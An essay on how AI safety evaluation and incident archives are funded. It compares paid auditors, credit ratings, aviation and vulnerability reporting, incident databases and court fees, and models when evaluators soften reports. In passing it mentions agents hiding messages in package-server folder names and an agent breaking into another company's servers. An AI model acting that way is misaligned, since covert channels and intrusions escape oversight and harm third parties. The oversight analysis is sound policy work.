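No experiment has tested whether AI evaluators go easier on developers who pay them. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid the private auditor who measured its emissions and sent the results to the state pollution regulator.

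The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Of 473 factories, they randomly chose 233 for the reform and left the other 240 under the old rules. For two years, the reformed system worked as follows:

- Each factory received a randomly assigned auditor and could not choose its own.
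- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover proper measurement.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories soon after the auditor's visit and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old rules, a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter such as soot and dust), but independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent. At least 52 of every 100 factories were therefore over the limit but reported as within it.

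Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit, and the pollution they reported was 50 to 70 percent higher. The difference also held when the economists compared the same auditors' work under both sets of rules, so the reform probably did not merely attract more honest auditors.

The reform also led factories to pollute less. At the end of the experiment, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of factories and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation is a measure of how much emissions vary from factory to factory). The worst polluters made most of the cuts. Reported pollution rose while actual pollution fell, so a regulator who looked only at the audit reports would have thought the reform had made the air dirtier. Similarly, if a change in who pays AI evaluators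 leads them to report more problems at a developer, the count alone won't show whether its models have become more dangerous.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Until around 1970, the large American agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began to charge issuers, the companies whose bonds they rate. Moody's made the change for corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in 1974.

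*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose on bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer.

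Investors still pay some smaller rating agencies. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's, which issuers pay, was slower to downgrade companies heading for default than Rapid Ratings, which its subscribers pay. But competition from an investor-paid agency can improve an issuer-paid agency's ratings. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings followed credit risk more closely after the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones began to rate the same companies.

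Some of the evidence favours payment by issuers. In *The Impact of Issuer-Pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties*, Bonsall (2014) found that ratings became more informative about companies' future performance after agencies first switched to charging issuers. A likely reason is that issuers shared more private information with agencies they had hired. Ratings can become both more generous and more informative if the agency knows more about every company but raises each grade a little.

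These studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because the payment systems were not randomly assigned, and an agency that switches systems may also change in other ways. But the agencies were large firms that depended on a reputation for accuracy, and this did not fully protect their ratings from the influence of how they were paid. That weakens the argument that Accenture would never write a lenient evaluation because it has too much to lose.

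### How closely AI evaluation resembles these cases

Frontier developers' safety policies set thresholds for stronger precautions, which are something like Gujarat's legal limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, according to thezvi. If an evaluator's judgement determines whether a developer has to slow down or spend more on security, the developer would gain most from a lenient result just below the threshold, which is where the Gujarat auditors' readings clustered.

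Checking an evaluator's work is harder in AI. An engineer can check a numerical chimney reading by repeating it the following week. An AI evaluator who reads thousands of transcripts has to judge what a model was trying to do, and two honest evaluators may disagree. METR's own team disagreed about parts of the November evidence. Gujarat's factories could also draw on a market of auditors, whereas NPR cites an estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses one may not find another.

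There is little evidence so far that paying an evaluator secures more information, though Bonsall's explanation suggests that a developer might tell a hired evaluator more than an uninvited one. Anthropic gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data" without paying it, while OpenAI restricted all four of its evaluators, whoever paid them. Access seems to depend more on what the developer is willing to reveal, and an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to invite it back. METR admitted after the Hugging Face investigation that the prospect of another invitation had affected its drafting. Donations alone can't free METR from needing the developer's approval in the way that the Gujarat reform freed auditors from needing the factory's.

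### Speed, scale and the lack of alternatives

Defenders of having developers pay for evaluation can point to how quickly it started. Anthropic had an agreement with Accenture six days after Amodei's essay, whereas Illinois won't require yearly audits until 2028. A developer can also pay for work on a scale few donors would support. Evaluators also need training. The industry body Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, so a new public fund might struggle to find anyone to hire.

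The argument about speed is partly about who sets the schedule, because a developer can get a quick evaluation by giving the evaluator too little time to find much. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before the model's release. It reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days, NPR reports. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are so rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

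Some funding is available from sources other than developers. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on donated money, and Anthropic has discussed having METR and other organisations carry out parts of embedded evaluation with their own funding. But donations probably can't support a permanent team at every frontier developer, so refusing all developer money today would mean much less evaluation.

A developer can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Anthropic could put the same money in a trust that selects evaluators and signs their contracts, much as Meta did for its Oversight Board, without any new law. Accenture could still apply for the work. The trust would take some months to set up, and until then a direct contract with a fixed end date would be reasonable. The end date matters because Accenture will become more dependent if it hires hundreds of people whose salaries rely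 on one client. If Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors in 2028, it will start with the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

### What each remedy would change

An evaluator may care deeply about the truth, but a rule-maker can also look at its financial incentives. Honest work pays at least as well as a softened report if

*sL* ≥ *qV* + *k*

where *s* is the chance that someone exposes the softened report, and *L* is what the evaluator then loses. The business it has with the developer is worth *V*, and *q* is the chance that an honest but unwelcome report would cost it that business. The last term, *k*, is what the evaluator saves by doing careless work.

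A hypothetical evaluator has a $5 million contract with a developer and a 30 percent risk of losing it if it reports an unwelcome finding. Softening the report avoids that expected loss of $1.5 million, and careless work saves another $200,000, for a total gain of $1.7 million. If exposure would cost the evaluator $4 million, someone would have to expose at least 42.5 percent of softened reports for honesty to be as profitable.

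**Assignment by a third party** reduces *q*, because the developer can no longer drop the evaluator for an unwelcome finding. If *q* falls to zero in the invented case, exposing 5 percent of softened reports is enough. Random assignment suits factories better than frontier models, since an evaluator who understands biological risks may know little about hacking. A third party could instead draw at random from the evaluators qualified for each job. But with only two or three candidates, a developer could often guess which one would be chosen and try to win them over in advance.

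**Flat fees** stop a developer from offering more for a lenient report. They do little by themselves about *q*, because the developer can still hire a different evaluator next year. They can also encourage careless work, because the evaluator keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so the fee has to be high enough to cover a thorough job, as it was in Gujarat.

Re-checks raise *s*. Without them, even a randomly assigned evaluator on a flat fee has no financial reason to do careful work, because *s* is zero and careless work still saves $200,000. In AI, a second evaluator could classify a random sample of the same stored transcripts without seeing the first evaluator's answers. Large disagreements would call for an explanation rather than an automatic penalty, since evaluators will sometimes disagree honestly. The developer would have to preserve the transcripts and the model version involved, and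 a third party would have to choose the sample.

**Bans on other business** reduce *V*. If the invented evaluator also sells the developer $20 million of consulting, the right side rises to $7.7 million. That is more than the $4 million it could lose, so dishonesty would be more profitable even if exposure were certain. If the evaluator were assigned at random, the consulting would still be at risk, and the right side would be $6.2 million. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also created the PCAOB, barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A similar ban would force Accenture to choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling Claude. It would also rule out some large firms that could otherwise provide staff quickly.

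**A right to publish** makes a softened conclusion harder to hide, because outsiders can compare it with the evidence. It is also the only one of these remedies that stops a developer from suppressing an honest report. Apollo and METR each have part of this right, since they can disclose that a redaction weakened a conclusion. For the right to be complete, someone other than the developer would have to settle disputes over redactions.

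The Gujarat experiment doesn't show which of these remedies works best. Every factory in the reformed group had a randomly assigned auditor, central payment at a flat fee and re-checks, so Duflo and colleagues showed that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. A legislature that adopted only flat fees could not expect the same results. The bonus for accuracy began in the second year, so comparing the two years gives a hint about its effect, but the auditors had also had a year to learn how the re-checks worked. The experiment did not test a ban on other business or a right to publish.

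There are too few frontier developers for a trial like Gujarat's, but a trial could randomize incident files instead. An access office or fund could randomly assign a hundred similar files to evaluators working under different rules, with re-checks for only half of the files. A separate team would then review all hundred without knowing which rules had applied. Such a trial could test only one or two remedies at a time, and evaluators who knew they were in an experiment might take more care than usual. It could still show whether re-checks are worth their cost before a law requires them for everyone.

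## Public budgets, grants, memberships and sponsorship

Governments, foundations, commercial sponsors and paying members already fund several large collections of safety records. Few of these include an AI developer's own logs, but some have run for decades, long enough to show who gets the records under each arrangement and what happens when funding is uncertain.

### Pilots' reports: the regulator pays and NASA runs the system

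NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976, to the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

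Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use the Aviation Safety Reporting System to report mistakes and near misses voluntarily. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the system and NASA runs it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA realised that people would not trust a reporting programme run by the agency that could punish them. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the person reporting. That person also gets some protection from fines and action against their licence.

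The system is cheap to run. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the contract for processing aviation reports at about $3 million a year, almost all of it for labour. NASA expected up to 126,000 of these reports a year, or about $24 each. That excludes the time people spend writing reports, usually about half an hour each, which NASA values at $3.3 million a year for the aviation system and a smaller one for railways combined. Airlines also collect about 85 percent of the aviation reports through their own systems and forward them.

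The same filing puts the cost of the railway system at about $3 million too, but for only 4,000 expected reports, or $750 each. AI incidents are also likely to be few, so the railway figure is the better guide to the cost of a system of short, voluntary AI reports. Neither figure is a guide to the cost of full incident logs. An analyst can read a pilot's account in minutes, but an agent's transcripts may run to millions of tokens and need a security review. The invented access office therefore spends $38,000 preparing each incident, about 1,600 times the aviation figure.

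When a report points to a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Anyone can search a selection of the reports online for free. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify reports and that, because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may not mean a rise in danger. Researchers also can't check a report with the person who filed it, because NASA cannot trace a report to its source once it has removed the identifying details. The budget limits improvements. When members of the public asked for a reporting form that works well on phones, NASA replied that it was considering this, "pending resource availability".

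An AI regulator could copy aviation's separation between the agency that pays and the agency that reads the reports, but anonymity would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft into the same airports, while there are only a few frontier developers, so a description of what an agent did would often reveal which company built it. The aviation system also excludes accidents and crimes, whereas many of the most important AI incident logs record actual harm.

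### One day's notice for the catalogue of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw an identifying number, so that the people who find it, fix it and install the fix know they mean the same one. The records are free to everyone. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for the programme, and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation runs it.

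On 15 April 2025, a MITRE vice-president warned in a letter that the company's contract for the CVE program was about to expire and that the government seemed to have no plan to renew it. The $57.8 million contract had one day left, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*. If it had lapsed, MITRE would have stopped recording new flaws and the website would eventually have gone offline, although the old records would have stayed on the code-sharing site GitHub. That evening, CISA used an option to extend the contract by 11 months.

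Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, later denied that funding had ever been short and blamed "a contract administration issue". That is hard to reconcile with MITRE's statement at the time, in which it thanked the agency for identifying "incremental funding". Even if Hartman is right, an administrative problem at one agency came within a day of stopping a service that security teams use worldwide.

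The CVE programme's finances look safer. CISA told its board in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a CSO Online report copied on longform.social. ThreatBeat's *CVE program funding secured easing fears of repeat crisis* cites sources who say the programme appears to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. But ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that even the board cannot see the new contract, so the catalogue's users can't tell when the next funding deadline falls.

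Efforts to change who pays for the CVE programme or who makes its decisions have made less progress. Several board members set up a CVE Foundation to move the programme to a nonprofit with public and private funding, according to The Record. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role into law through the yearly defence bill. In August, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that formalising the programme could strengthen it, but that officials warned against rules that could limit its ability to adapt.

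The CVE programme needs to adapt because AI tools are finding flaws much faster than people did. By mid-September 2026 it had published more than 67,000 records for the year, with 96,000 forecast by December, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*. The service is free, so the extra work brings in no extra income. CISA has responded with a plan to improve the quality of the records but has set no deadlines. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports that security experts are sceptical, partly because the agency has not released the baseline figures outsiders would need to measure any improvement.

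A funding lapse would do more damage to an access office for AI safety data than to CVE. CVE's old records could stay on GitHub because they were already public, but nobody could post an agent's attack transcripts there. If the hypothetical office closed, its researchers would lose access the same day, and somebody would still have to guard the records. A government contract for such an office should name an institution to take over the archive and require a year's notice before the funding ends. A reserve of $3 million, half the office's yearly fixed cost, would also carry it through a delay much longer than CVE's.

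### What governments have budgeted for AI

*Message Incoming*, a proposal by Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), would have Congress create a national hub for voluntary reports of AI incidents, modelled partly on ASRS and CVE. They estimated its cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. The lower figure comes from the initial funding of the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For the upper figure, they cite a compulsory reporting scheme for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But that scheme received $73.9 million in 2024, almost three times their upper figure, and they don't explain the difference.

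The invented office's $12 million a year for free access falls inside their range, but it is more than the American institute's entire starting budget. CAISI exists mainly to test models and develop standards. If it had to build an archive of incident logs without extra money, it would do less testing. The archive would also be easy to postpone, because new models usually have release dates and the archive would have no deadline.

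Britain started its institute on a larger scale, with £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The money pays for skilled staff and computing, which would help the institute examine a developer's incident log. But the institute works with companies by agreement and has no legal power to demand their records. A developer that lets the institute test a model may also set conditions on who else can learn the details, so public funding doesn't guarantee that the public can see them.

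Croxton and colleagues argue that a law would protect their hub, while existing incident databases depend on the continued support of the organisations behind them. A law would make the hub harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund it and could leave it with too few staff to carry out its legal duty.

### The AI Incident Database looks for sponsors

The AI Incident Database is the best known of those existing databases. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in 2018, and a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it. Editors collect public reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the press, then group and label them. Anyone can read the database or download a complete copy for free. It rarely contains a developer's own records. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would add theirs, but in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026)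 he concedes that after eight years this has not happened as planned.

In January 2026, McGregor asked for money to support the AI Incident Database (AIID). He reports in *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) that the database has always had a tight budget and that its hosting costs jumped in December 2025, when traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free. In November alone, users had transferred enough data to download the whole database almost 80,000 times, and he suspects that some of them were AI agents. The post gives the number of active users in 2025 (over 400,000) and the number of reports (over 5,000), but not income or spending, so donors can't tell how close the database is to financial trouble.

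McGregor does not think philanthropy is suited to keeping a project running, though he invites foundations to prove him wrong. Foundations often prefer to fund new work, and a grant to clean up old records or renew a server contract is hard to publicize. METR, which refuses developers' money for its evaluations, also depends on donors, but it can offer them reports on new models. The Frontier Model Forum launched the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists. The fund pays for research projects but gives no one a right to read a developer's logs.

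Grants are better suited to costs that end when the grant does. A foundation that gave the hypothetical office $2 million a year could cover 100 projects a year at a marginal cost of $20,000 each. If the foundation left after three years, the office would admit fewer teams but could stay open. If the grant had instead paid a third of the $6 million fixed cost, losing it would put the whole archive at risk.

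The database's own solution is sponsorship from companies that help others manage AI risks and comply with the law. McGregor announced a one-year trial with a limited number of independent safety and compliance organisations, led by Trustible, one such company. Sponsors get a direct say in the database's development, chances to advertise their sponsorship, and "early and guaranteed access to incident data and metadata".

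### What early access is worth

The database's operator could reasonably charge for guaranteed access, because a firm that builds a product on the database needs a connection that keeps working when traffic surges, and providing one costs money. Most readers lose nothing if a company pays for a reliable feed while the website and the download stay free. The operator could also charge users who download thousands of copies, since they cause much of the expense.

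Early access is harder to defend because its value depends on other people waiting. Suppose being first with news of incidents would win a compliance firm five more clients, each paying $20,000 a year. Early access would then be worth up to $100,000 a year to the firm. If all its competitors became sponsors too, none would be first, and most of that value would disappear. A database that sells early access can therefore charge more by admitting fewer sponsors.

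Giving sponsors early access would at present mainly disadvantage compliance firms that don't sponsor, because most of the underlying stories have already appeared in the news. A researcher counting incidents over five years can wait a week for the labels. McGregor's post doesn't specify how early sponsors will see the data, or whether anyone else will have to wait longer than before. If the sponsors' money paid for an editor who cut the time to publication from 30 days to ten, the public would be better off even if sponsors saw each entry on the fifth day. If the editors worked no faster and held back finished entries to give sponsors a head start, everyone else would wait longer.

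The harm would be much greater if an access office sold early sight of developers' own records, which have not been in the news. Suppose a log contains evidence of a flaw in software that 10,000 organisations run, and 50 of them subscribe to a service that gives two weeks' notice. The other 9,950 stay exposed for those two weeks while knowledge of the flaw spreads outside the company that has to fix it. An investor could also use the notice to sell shares in the developer. An office should warn people according to what they need to repair or protect, as OpenAI and JFrog did with the Artifactory flaws, and never according to what they pay.

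The sponsors' say in development also calls for some caution, because compliance firms have more interest in incidents that worry corporate customers, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy, than in harm to people who will never buy compliance software. Nobody has shown that sponsors have skewed the database, but its editors could guard against this by deciding what counts as an incident without the sponsors' input and publishing the reasons for any change.

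Croxton and colleagues propose a hub where organisations could get faster or fuller access to others' incident reports by reporting their own incidents rather than by paying. They would have to let other contributors see redacted versions of their reports. This gives companies a reason to report, but leaves out universities and newspapers that have no incidents of their own.

### Members who share with one another

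A membership scheme can restrict its information to the organisations that pay or contribute. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is one such scheme for American state and local governments, which use it to warn one another about cyberattacks and get help with them. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used to pay most of the cost, and thousands of governments belonged for free. CISA cut part of the funding in March 2025 and ended its agreement with the nonprofit on 30 September, and paid membership began the next day.

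When a member leaves such a club, the others lose its information. Suppose 1,000 towns share warnings and each detects one new attack a year. If a fee drives out 400 of them, those towns lose every shared warning and the 600 that stay lose 40 percent of theirs. The towns that leave are probably those with the smallest budgets and the fewest security staff, and attackers may well prefer to target them. A frontier developer could easily afford a fee, but if a scheme is also meant to collect reports from hospitals, schools and small firms using AI, a fee could drive them out too. Such a scheme would do better to let anyone report for free, give urgent warnings to everyone, and charge only for extra services.

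The large developers fund an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025, its members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This sharing could improve safety. For example, if one company finds that its agents can pass messages through the folder names on a package server, the others can check their own servers within days. The agreement does not entitle regulators, researchers or smaller developers to the same warning.

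Companies will tell a few competitors things they would not tell the public because each extra reader adds some risk. McGregor points out that a company's honest account of how its AI hurt someone is the kind of document a plaintiff's lawyer would love to find. Imagine a developer that would lose $10 million if an incident report leaked, and that expects lessons worth $200,000 from other members in return for sharing it. If each organisation that reads the report has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the rest, the expected loss with *n* readers is

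$10 million × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

With four other developers as readers, this comes to about $40,000, and sharing is clearly worthwhile. With 500 readers, it comes to about $3.9 million, and the developer would share nothing. The break-even point is 20 readers. A club also knows who its readers are and can expel one that leaks, which lowers the risk further.

The same calculation gives members a reason to tell the public less. Once they have promised one another confidentiality, a company that publishes its own incident may reveal something it learned from a competitor, so its lawyers will advise against publishing. Members are particularly likely to keep a shared weakness private. If they had all been using the same unsafe method to isolate their agents, each would want to fix it without its customers hearing about it.

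### Insurers' pools of loss data

Pooling claims data would give each insurer a larger sample for setting premiums, but an insurer with better data than its competitors can pick the safer customers, so it has a reason not to share. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), attributes some of the weakness of cyber insurance to insurers withholding data. Cyber insurance covers somewhere between 1 and 10 percent of losses from cyber incidents. American law already lets insurers pool claims data without breaching antitrust rules, so the obstacle is mostly commercial. In 2021, major cyber insurers finally set up a joint company, CyberAcuView, which gives its members analysis of their combined data.

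Medicine has a more encouraging precedent. When insurance premiums for anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, their professional society and the insurers began to study confidential malpractice claims together. This became the Closed Claims Project, which produced advice on safer practice, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for those who followed it. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues cite sources that credit the project with a large part of this decline, though monitoring equipment also improved over those decades. The advice was available to anaesthetists everywhere without the individual claims being made public.

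For AI, Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers (which insure insurers) to build a shared incident database from public reports and their customers' private records. It would include estimated losses, causes and, where possible, tool logs, redacted transcripts and reasoning traces. That would be closer to safety data than anything in the AI Incident Database. The lead author works for an AI insurer that would benefit from the shared data, but his co-authors include people from several other insurers, universities and AI developers. The proposal doesn't set a budget or membership fee.

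They offer two reasons why insurers might share data this time. AI changes so fast that loss data go out of date within months, which makes hoarding them less profitable. And figures such as how often a model invents facts can't help an attacker or expose anyone's personal details. But if data lose their value in months, an insurer has more reason to use them alone while they are fresh. And the log of an agent that broke into another company's servers could help an attacker a great deal, so a pool might collect harmless errors and miss the incidents that matter most.

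The pool would also depend on what customers tell their insurers. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, and that voluntary schemes are unlikely to get developers to share near misses that would hurt their reputation. They conclude that governments must require some disclosure. The American government's AI Action Plan recommended a centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure, but Trout and colleagues say the work appears to have stalled, and Congress has repeatedly let the law that supports such centres lapse.

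Nuclear power may be the closest match for frontier developers, because it also has few operators and an accident at one can damage them all. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators formed an institute that inspects plants and pools incident data, and their mutual insurer gives discounts for good results. Serious incidents have since fallen sharply. But the institute was never the only check on its members. A federal regulator could also inspect their plants and shut them down, and frontier developers have no such regulator.

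A developers' club could let in some outsiders. On the figures in the example above, a developer with four fellow members could accept 16 research groups as readers before sharing stopped being worthwhile. But researchers publish for a living, so the developer may consider them more of a risk. If it thought each group was ten times as likely to leak as another developer, it would accept only one. Clubs will therefore probably stay small unless an outsider has leverage over them. A government that gives a club money or legal protection could require the club's staff to publish, every quarter, how many incidents members had shared, what kinds they were and which remained unfixed.

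## How cost recovery can suppress reporting and publication

A developers' club keeps its reports from the public partly because every extra reader might leak them. Fees can also keep reports from the public, even when nobody fears a leak. A high price drives readers away, as it did in Ireland and at X. A badly chosen charge can also change what record holders are willing to report, collect and publish.

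### A charge for every report

In an invented case, a regulator needs $12 million a year and expects developers to file 400 incident reports, so it charges $30,000 for each. A developer that hides an incident risks a $1 million penalty. If there is only a 2 percent chance that anyone finds out, silence costs $20,000 on average, which is $10,000 less than reporting. A developer that looks only at these sums will report if

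*f* ≤ *dP*

where *f* is the charge, *d* the chance of discovery and *P* the penalty. At a charge of $30,000, either the chance of discovery has to reach 3 percent or the penalty has to reach $1.5 million.

The charge per report also rises as the number of reports falls, so developers that keep reporting pay more when others stop. To raise the same $12 million, the regulator would have to charge $40,000 per report if it received 300 reports and $60,000 if it received 200.

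The regulator could instead wait until the end of the year and divide its bill among developers in proportion to the number of reports each filed. A developer with 200 of the 400 reports would then save only about $15,000 by leaving one out, which is less than the expected penalty, because its other 199 reports would each cost slightly more. A developer with ten would still save more than $29,000, so smaller developers would gain the most from withholding a report.

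A charge suppresses reporting only where it is easy not to report. Britain's company register, Companies House, earned £41.1 million from companies registering information and £14.2 million from selling services, according to the Office of Fair Trading's *The commercial use of public information (CUPI)* (2006). Companies House knows which companies exist and when their accounts are due, so it can tell when a document is missing. Nobody outside an AI developer knows how many of its test runs went wrong, and its staff often have to judge whether a near miss counts. The developer could also combine ten related events into one report and pay $30,000 instead of $300,000.

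No one seems to have measured how a charge per report affects safety reporting. The closest evidence concerns penalties. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine safety-critical American industries. They warn that voluntary reporting to a regulator would be ineffective if the prospect of fines deterred people, and suggest that a government may need separate systems for learning from incidents and holding companies to account. A $30,000 charge is smaller than most fines, but a developer that reports is certain to pay it.

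The simplest safeguard is to make reporting free and base the levy on something developers can't reduce by withholding reports, such as revenue. Having more channels for discovering incidents also helps. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7 percent of all reports and add information to another 7 percent. If separate channels for employees, customers and victims raised the chance of discovering a hidden AI incident from 2 to 10 percent, hiding it would cost the developer $100,000 on average. Such channels would help less with internal tests, which may have only a few witnesses.

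### An office that loses money by publishing

At a price of $50,000, the invented access office serves 200 projects and covers its costs. Suppose it then publishes a free summary of its incidents, and 80 of its 300 potential teams find everything they need there. Demand falls from 300 − 2*p* to 220 − 2*p*, where *p* is the price in thousands of dollars. The office can now raise at most $4.05 million above its marginal cost, which is less than its fixed cost of $6 million.

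| Invented office | Most profitable price | Projects served | Income above marginal cost | After $6 million fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free summary | $85,000 | 130 | $8.45 million | $2.45 million surplus |
| Summary satisfies the 80 teams that would pay most | $65,000 | 90 | $4.05 million | $1.95 million shortfall |
| Summary satisfies 80 teams at random | $85,000 | About 95 | $6.2 million | $0.2 million surplus |

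The formula implicitly assumes that the summary satisfies the 80 teams that would have paid the most. If the summary satisfied teams at random, the office could still cover its costs, but only by raising its price from $50,000 to at least about $73,500. At that price, it would serve about 112 projects instead of 200.

The public gains in either case, because 80 teams and anyone else who reads the summary get their answers free. But the office's managers have to balance a budget, and under the formula they can afford to satisfy only about 40 teams. They could stay below that number without suppressing anything outright, by publishing a year late or leaving out the table that most readers want. They would still have good reason to publish an attractive catalogue, since it might bring in teams that hadn't known the records existed.

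Ordnance Survey, the British mapping agency, had a written policy that protected its sales in this way. OFT found that the agency could refuse to license its data for any product that had the same or a similar use as one it sold or planned to sell. An access office with such a policy could sell yearly incident statistics and forbid researchers to publish their own. Ordnance Survey said it was following European case law on intellectual property. OFT accepted that this case law set the limit of what a dominant seller must license, but wanted public bodies to be more flexible.

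A short licence can exclude a competitor as effectively as a refusal. When the British government invited bids for a four-year contract to supply address data, the company Intelligent Addressing complained that Ordnance Survey would license the necessary data for only one year. The company could not make a valid bid, while Ordnance Survey could offer all four years itself. Researchers planning a three-year study of incident logs would face the same difficulty if an office renewed their access one year at a time, especially if the office disliked their first findings.

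The office would have no financial reason to hold back the free summary if a levy paid its fixed cost of $6 million and each project paid its marginal cost of $20,000. If the summary then cut the number of projects from 260 to 180, fees and costs would both fall by $1.6 million, and the office would need the same $6 million as before. A legal deadline for the summary would also be useful, because an office can be slow for reasons other than money.

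### What American courts did with a surplus

PACER, short for Public Access to Court Electronic Records, lets the public read federal court documents online and charges by the page. A 2002 law allowed the courts to charge fees "only to the extent necessary", and the Senate committee that considered the bill wanted the courts to move towards free access. But the price rose from 7 cents a page in 2002 to 8 cents in 2005 and 10 cents in 2012, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *National Veterans Legal Services Program v. United States of America* (2024).

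By the end of 2006, the courts had collected $32.2 million more in fees than they had spent. Instead of cutting the price, they used the fees to pay for more things, including courtroom technology, an online system for managing jurors, a notification system under the Violent Crime Control Act, and a study of whether the federal filing system could give access to state court documents. According to the complaint described by Courthouse News, the money bought audio systems and flat-screen televisions for jurors. Yearly fee income grew from about $102.5 million in fiscal 2010 to $146.4 million in 2016, and totaled more than $920 million over those seven years.

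Three nonprofits sued in 2016, arguing that the law allowed the courts to recover only the marginal cost of running PACER. The government argued that the courts could spend the fees much more broadly on providing information electronically. The district court rejected both readings in 2018. It allowed the courts to spend fees on the electronic filing system and bankruptcy notices, but not on the juror system, the crime notifications, the state-court study or most of the courtroom technology. An appeals court agreed with the district court's reading in 2020, but left open whether every expense of the filing system qualified.

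The government settled for $125 million, of which at least $100 million goes to users. The Federal Circuit upheld the settlement on 20 March 2026 in *NVLSP v. US*. Each user gets back up to the first $350 they paid, and those who paid more share the rest in proportion to what they paid above $350 (FindLaw's copy of the opinion, *National Veterans Legal Services Program v. United States*).

PACER is good evidence that an institution can come to depend on fees from its readers. *Judge Approves $125 Million Settlement in PACER Fees Lawsuit* (Thomsen, 2024) reported that after the 2018 ruling, the courts turned to Congress to fund the programmes that the fees had improperly supported. An official who had proposed free access in 2010 would therefore have needed new money for the jurors' system as well as for PACER. But the dispute was about the price of reading documents, and the case doesn't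 show that the courts withheld any.

The legal limit on fees was in force throughout. Senator Joe Lieberman, who had sponsored the 2002 law, warned in 2009 that the fees were well above PACER's cost, yet the improper spending continued until 2018. A law for an access office should require an outside auditor to publish each year what the fees paid for, and should require the office to return any surplus by lowering its price the next year.

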